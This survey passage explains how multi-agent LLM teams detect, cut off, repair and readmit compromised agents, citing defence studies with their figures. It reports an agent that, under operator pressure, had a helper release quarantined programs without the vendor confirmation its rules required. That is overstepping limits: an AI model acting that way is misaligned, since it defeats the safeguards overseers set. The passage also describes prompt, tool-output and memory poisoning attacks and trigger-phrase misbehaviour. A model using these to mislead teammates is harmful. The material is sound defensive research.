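Strict checkers stop many true claims. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a model for scoring mathematical answers that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Another checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If 50 out of 1,000 claims were false and the same rates applied, the results would be:

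| Checker | False claims stopped | True claims stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 49 of 50 | 372 of 950 |
| Lenient | 33 of 50 | 154 of 950 |

The program in *From Spark to Fire* reduces this problem by treating many claims as uncertain instead of false. Its small screening model wrongly marked only 2.3% of unsupported claims as supported, but the published rates imply that it recognised at most 57% of supported claims. Speed mode labels the claims the model doesn't recognise as supported and lets them through unless they appear to contradict the record, while Strict mode does the extra work of checking each one again. Every test of the defence included a planted claim, so the results don't show how much the program would disrupt a healthy team.

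Corrections can also overshoot. Suppose a worker estimates 12 when the true figure is 10, and two checkers each tell it to subtract 2 before either sees the other's message. The worker ends up at 8. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) shows mathematically that a group's beliefs can become unstable when corrections are too strong given how late they arrive, but its experiments on ordinary factual questions were inconclusive.

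### Claims already in memory

Blocking a message doesn't remove what agents have already stored, as the smart-home test of Airlock showed. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 24 facts, six of them wrong, and let it store conclusions based on them. The agent answered 90.7% of later questions correctly when they corrected a wrong fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when they also removed the conclusion. The longer they waited to correct a fact, the more conclusions the agent had based on it.

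Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a wrong fact needed repair, so deleting all of them would go too far. Suppose a supplier qualifies if it has certificate A or certificate B. If A is missing, the supplier still qualifies because of B. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) therefore keeps a conclusion that has independent support. But if the supplier needs both certificates, B alone is not enough, and Chae and colleagues found that keeping every conclusion with one sound source leaves such errors in place. In their method, a language model recorded which facts supported each conclusion when the agent stored it. For the longest chains of reasoning, tracing these records found only about half of the dependent conclusions, but 95–100% of the wrong ones.

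Agents may also have summarised a false claim or acted on it. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that withdraws beliefs derived from a false entry, quarantines affected summaries until it can rebuild them, reverses the actions it can and logs the rest. The system can repair only what it has a record of, so a conclusion an agent drew without noting its source stays in place.

An agent's memory may reject a correction that comes too late. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied a store of records that an agent writes for itself. Such a store can become 99% false without any attacker. If each new entry must agree with the majority of the store, a mostly false store admits more false entries and rejects the correction. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that a belief is harder to remove from a group of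 agents than to keep out.

A check on stored claims should therefore compare them with the original documents instead of counting how many entries agree. But if one agent keeps adding false entries, removing them one at a time may never clear them all, and the operator may have to cut off the agent.

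## Compromised agents: cutting off, replacing or repairing them, and what the team loses

An operator can deal with a compromised agent itself, not only its messages, by cutting its links to the other agents, expelling it, or replacing it and repairing the agents it has misled. The operator can mistakenly do any of these to a sound agent, and even cutting off an agent that is compromised may remove something the team needs.

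### Three ways to deal with an attacker

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains attacks by cutting links between agents. The agents discuss a question in rounds, each reading its neighbours' messages and replying. After each round, the program builds a graph of who said what to whom. A graph neural network, a model that learns from such graphs, then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. If the network flags an agent, the program removes that agent's outgoing links for the next round. The agent can still read the others' messages but can't send them any.

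The researchers trained the detector on teams of eight agents and used it on larger teams without retraining. In a team of 65, the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds fell from 51% to 12%. But when agents based on Claude 3.5 Haiku received malicious tool output, the share was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with the defence than without it, in all four team structures. The detector also needs at least one round of messages, and by then the attacker may have misled other agents.

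*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces and repairs compromised agents instead of cutting them off. It distinguishes attackers, which someone has tampered with directly, from infected agents, which started with the right answer and changed it after reading others' messages. An infected agent must have caught the error from a neighbour, so if the detector flags an agent as infected but finds nothing wrong with its neighbours, it either clears the agent or looks among the neighbours for a compromised one it missed.

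INFA-Guard then replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's role, memory and tools. Infected agents stay in the team, but a language model rewrites their replies to remove misleading content. This preserves the links between agents, but the team may lose skills. If the attacker was the only agent that could search a legal database, the team can no longer search it after the replacement.

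Zhou and colleagues tested expulsion using an existing program, AgentXposed-Kick. It builds a personality profile of each agent, interrogates the suspicious ones and removes any it classifies as malicious.

### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues built teams of agents on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B and linked them in chains, trees, stars and random networks. The attacks planted misleading material in an agent's prompt, harmful instructions in a tool's output, or false information in an agent's memory. The table gives the share of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds in random networks, with GPT-4o-mini before the slash and Qwen3 after it.

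| Attack | No defence | Cut links | Expel | Replace and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, common-sense questions | 59% / 79% | 32% / 26% | 49% / 78% | 23% / 13% |
| Prompt, exam questions | 41% / 58% | 18% / 23% | 41% / 60% | 15% / 20% |
| Prompt, school mathematics | 18% / 11% | 7% / 3% | 36% / 11% | 7% / 3% |
| Tool output | 68% / 14% | 13% / 7% | 50% / 8% | 2% / 4% |
| Memory | 38% / 44% | 18% / 13% | 25% / 44% | 6% / 9% |

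The attack does not cause all of these errors. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini agents missed about 29% of the common-sense questions before exchanging any messages.

Expulsion did badly, and on the mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini it did worse than no defence. But each program in the table has its own detector. If AgentXposed seldom found the real attacker, its results show little about the effect of expelling the right agent.

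The comparison between cutting and repairing has a similar problem. INFA-Guard used GPT-4o to rewrite the infected agents' replies, with instructions to give the correct answer. Agents running on the weaker GPT-4o-mini therefore got help with the questions as well as protection from the attack. That help probably doesn't explain all of repair's lead, because the lead on the common-sense questions was even larger with Qwen3-235B, which is generally at least as capable as GPT-4o.

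Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, later retested both defences with GPT-4o-mini agents and found a smaller difference. In random networks, INFA-Guard beat cutting links by 1 to 8 percentage points against four of the five attacks and did slightly worse against the other. Cutting links did better in some of the chain, tree and star networks. Yan and colleagues were promoting their own rival program, which beat both defences in nearly every test.

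The program PropGuard allows a cleaner comparison between repairing and cutting, because it was also tested in a version that used the same detector but cut links instead of making repairs. The full version traces the trouble to the earliest bad message, memory or tool result, corrects it, and reruns the steps that depended on it. The table shows how often most agents in the team gave the right answer or resisted the attack.

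| Attack | No defence | Cut links | Repair at the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 55% | 77% | 83% |
| Tool output | 52% | 87% | 97% |
| Memory | 53% | 85% | 93% |

Cutting alone achieved more than three quarters of the improvement. Repair added another 7 to 10 percentage points, but it works only if the team can run the later steps again. For example, the team can redo a calculation that used a false figure but can't take back an email that quoted it.

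### When misled agents keep the error alive

Dealing with the attackers may not be enough if other agents already believe them. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues let attackers into a team for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also treated the infected agents. When the infected agents were left untreated, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks. It also kept rising between the first and third rounds, because those agents kept repeating what they had heard.

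Magistrali and Shani (2026) found in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* that a team can also recover by itself. Twelve agents based on Llama-3.1-8B worked in changing pairs and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, under instructions that rewarded agreement. The researchers then turned six of them into attackers that always chose to dismiss. The remaining agents' average probability of dismissing the alert rose from about 0.53 to 0.69. After the researchers removed or replaced the attackers, it fell back close to its original level, even when the attack had lasted 30 rounds.

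The likely reason is that each agent remembered only its last five interactions. An agent took part in about two per round, so it forgot the attackers within a few rounds. In the model Magistrali and Shani fitted to normal behaviour, a small deviation shrinks to about 47% of its size each time the agents' memories are completely replaced, so an excess of 0.16 would fall to about 0.07 and then to 0.03.

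Individual teams differed in ways the averages don't show. When fresh agents with empty memories replaced the attackers, all four teams ended within 0.05 of their own starting level. Three of four did when the researchers made the attackers honest but kept their memories, and only one of four did when the researchers removed the attackers. Removal leaves six agents, so the average fluctuates more, and the researchers watched the three groups for different lengths of time. The results are therefore weak evidence that replacing attackers works better than removing them. A repeat of the replacement test with eight teams was inconclusive about whether the recovery lasts.

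Differences in the agents' memory could reconcile the two studies. Agents that soon forget may need no correction once the attacker is gone. But agents that keep the whole conversation, or write their conclusions to a shared file, can keep spreading the error indefinitely, so an operator has to correct them too.

These are old models. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and Qwen3-235B from 2025, and the agents in Wang and colleagues' study also ran on models from 2024. Yan and colleagues' paper is newer, but the models behind its agents are not. It confirms that repairing a compromised agent can work better than cutting it off, but it doesn't show how often the same attacks would succeed against a model from late 2026.

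### How false alarms wear down a team

Suppose a team has ten agents, one of them compromised, and a detector that catches 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In one round it flags an average of 0.9 guilty agents and

9 × 0.1 = 0.9

innocent ones, so an agent that it flags is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

If the program checks the team after every round and never restores a link, the mistakes add up. A sound agent avoids five false alarms in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, if the errors are independent. After five rounds the program has cut off an average of

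9 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 3.7

of the nine innocent agents. The later rounds do most of the damage for almost no benefit. After two rounds, the program has caught the attacker with a probability of 99% and cut off 1.7 innocent agents. The other three rounds cut off two more innocent agents and raise the chance of having caught the attacker by less than one percentage point. In a team with no attacker at all, the same rule would cut off 4.1 of the ten agents.

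Waiting for more than one alarm before cutting off an agent helps a great deal. The table shows what happens when the program requires a set number of alarms within the five rounds.

| Alarms needed | Innocent agents cut off | Chance of catching the attacker | Average rounds to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | Over 99.9% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Over 99.9% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 99.1% | 3.3 |

Waiting to cut off an agent gives an attacker another round or two to mislead its neighbours. A program could reduce that harm by blocking each suspicious message at once and permanently cutting off only repeat offenders.

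*To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes a system that filters individual messages and also removes an agent when more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries look like violations. In the tests, this rule caught every attacker and removed no sound agents from teams that were not under attack. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and independent errors, a sound agent would practically never reach the 17 alarms out of 20 needed for removal. But an attacker that misbehaved in only 15 of every 20 messages would never reach that number either, so the team would depend entirely on the message filter.

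A detector's false alarms may not be independent. It may flag the same sound agent every time because the agent writes in an unusual style, or because it is the only one that disagrees with a popular mistake. If the detector always makes the same errors, 0.9 sound agents are cut off in total instead of 3.7, but waiting for a second or third alarm would not save them. When the detector flags a lone dissenter, the team also loses the only agent disputing the mistake.

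### What the links are worth

The harm from a wrong cut depends on how much the team gained from the link. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, so each agent in a larger team had a smaller share of that budget.

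In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In another, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results, but the workers had no links to each other. The table gives average success rates, some calculated from the percentage changes the researchers report.

| Task | One agent | Team without links | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
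| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis gained from using a team because the work splits easily into separate parts. One agent could study the news about a company, another its official filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combined what they found. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the material and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which everyone could already see, to another, and used its budget on messages about them.

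The last two columns come closest to showing how the coordinator's links affected success. Without those links, the success rate was 6 to 11 percentage points lower on five of the six tasks and 7 points higher on command-line tasks. On Minecraft planning, though, an operator could have roughly doubled the coordinated team's success rate by giving the whole job to one agent.

Errors followed a similar pattern, though the best-known figures from the study are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams without links and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These factors come from records of the agents' work and estimate how much extra work their mistakes caused. They don't mean that the teams failed 17 times as often. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, teams without links 63.0% and teams with a coordinator 53.7%. The ratios to a single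 agent are

63.0 / 53.4 ≈ 1.18 and 53.7 / 53.4 ≈ 1.01

The factor of 17.2 is also not evidence of a cascade. The agents in those teams never read each other's messages, so a mistake could reach the final answer but not another agent. The coordinator helped by catching mistakes before they reached the final answer. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the teams, the size of the factor alone had no clear effect on success.

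Removing extra links can also save turns with little effect on success. In another kind of team, workers had a coordinator and could message each other too. These teams succeeded on 45.2% of tasks, compared with 46.3% for teams with only a coordinator. That difference is not statistically significant, but the extra links raised the average number of turns from 28 to 44.

*AgentSys* (2026) used separate worker agents to handle tool output so that it did not build up in the main agent's memory. The system completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62.5% when tool output went straight to the main agent, and the success rate of attacks fell from 8.6% to 0.8%. The small gain on ordinary tasks suggests that reading too much can hurt an agent's performance.

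Losing an agent may save a large team money. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Beyond that, each additional agent helped less while total token use kept rising.

The right number of links therefore depends on the task, much as an intermediate number was best for one of the two networks in the power-grid model. In Kim and colleagues' results, the most reliable predictor was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding others usually didn't help. If that holds for newer models, losing a teammate should matter less as single agents improve, at least for work one agent can do alone.

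### Cheap cuts and expensive ones

Cutting off an agent does little harm when another agent can do the same work and has time for it. In the research assistant, losing one of the four workers matters little if the others have room for its documents, but starts an overload if they don't. The harm is smaller still when the task divides into separate parts, because the other parts remain usable and the team can note in the final report what is missing.

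If a team loses its only specialist in some task, no other agent can do that work. Losing the coordinator can idle every worker at once, but a compromised coordinator is also the most dangerous agent to leave in place. In the LangGraph team, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent. The best preparation is a spare coordinator, which need not be especially capable. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in coordinated teams for web research, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one.

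The loss of a reviewer is harder to notice, because the team keeps working and may even look faster while nobody catches its mistakes. An operator who cuts off the reviewer should hold back the team's results until another reviewer is available.

An operator can compare the expected harm from cutting off a sound agent with that from leaving a compromised one in place. In the ten-agent example, an agent that the detector has flagged once has a 50% chance of being compromised. Suppose an attacker left in place would cause 10 hours of repair work, and losing a sound worker would delay the team by 2 hours. Leaving the agent alone would lose an average of 5 hours and cutting it off would lose 1, so cutting it off is the better choice. If the agent is a specialist whose absence would delay the team by 30 hours, cutting it off would lose an average of 15, and the operator should look for a way to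 limit what the agent can do while keeping it at work.

### Partial cuts

G-Safeguard's one-way cut, for example, lets an agent read its teammates' messages but not send them any. The agent can't mislead them by message, and it stays up to date in case the alarm was false. But if it is stealing data and can still send emails, it can pass on everything the team writes. An operator who fears leaks should therefore block what the agent can read. If the concern is false claims, the operator should block what it can write, including to shared files.

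Another option is to restrict what a suspect agent can send to other agents. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, one agent's message should contribute to another's work in a limited way, not control it unchecked. For example, a suspect agent might be allowed to return a date and a number in fixed fields, but no free text. The number could still be wrong, but the agent couldn't add a claim such as "the administrator has approved this payment".

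*AGENTCAP* (2026) limits an agent's permissions in steps, according to a trust score between 0 and 1. The score starts at 0.8, and each suspicious action multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row bring it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second, and after the third it loses all its permissions and goes into a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the system. Each normal action closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so an agent that fell to 0.39 after two suspicious actions would need 111 normal ones in a row to get back to 0.8.

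This arrangement tolerates occasional false alarms but not frequent ones. If the system wrongly marks 1% of a sound agent's actions as suspicious, the agent's score settles at about 0.77 on average. If it marks 10%, the average falls to 0.23, low enough to put the agent in the sandbox. The thresholds and rates therefore have to suit the detector. Across the settings tested, agents entered the sandbox after 1 to 10 suspicious actions.

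### Letting an agent back in

The 3.7 innocent agents in the earlier example stay cut off because the rule has no step for reconnecting them. A circuit breaker in front of a web service can send a trial request after a few seconds, and a correct answer is good evidence that the service has recovered. One correct answer from an agent is much weaker evidence, because a compromised agent may behave normally most of the time.

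Starting a fresh copy of the agent is often simplest. An operator can restart it from a known good version in seconds, and the main loss is what it had learned during the task. But the operator has to find the cause first. If a poisoned web page misled the old agent, the new one may read the same page and make the same mistake. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues that cleaning up an agent's memory can even do harm while the error remains in the files or databases the agent works with.

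If the agent's memory is too valuable to discard, the operator can test the agent before restoring its links. It could work on real tasks alongside the team while software compares its answers with the final results and nobody else reads them. The number of tests needed depends on how rare a failure the operator wants to rule out. If an agent misbehaves on 10% of tasks, the chance that it gets through 29 independent tests without a fault is

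0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

so 29 clean tests are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299. No number of ordinary tests will expose an agent that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase, which is another reason to prefer a fresh copy when the cause is unknown.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to score an agent's track record. Only outcomes judged by someone outside the agent can change its trust score, and each subject has a separate score, so an agent can't earn trust in medicine by writing good code. For important decisions, the system uses a cautious estimate that is lower when the sample is small, so an agent with 9 correct answers out of 10 gets 0.60, while one with 90 out of 100 gets 0.83.

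The scores also move halfway back to a neutral 0.5 every 30 days. This is sensible for a good record that has grown old, but it works badly for a compromised agent, whose score could rise from 0.1 to 0.3 after a month of doing nothing. An agent shouldn't return just because time has passed if nobody has repaired what went wrong.

A team also shouldn't readmit a compromised agent just because someone argues for it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol was in charge of two quarantined programs. The rules required confirmation from the software's vendor before their release. The operator blamed the agent for the quarantine, cited a report that the programs were harmless and demanded them back. The agent at first refused because the report was unverified, but when the pressure continued, it had a helper agent release both programs.

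The same could happen if one agent decides whether another may return to the team, since the suspect may be persuasive. Ordinary software can keep the suspect disconnected until the required evidence arrives, whatever either agent says. It can then restore access in stages, starting with read access, then messages that another agent checks, and finally permission to take irreversible actions.
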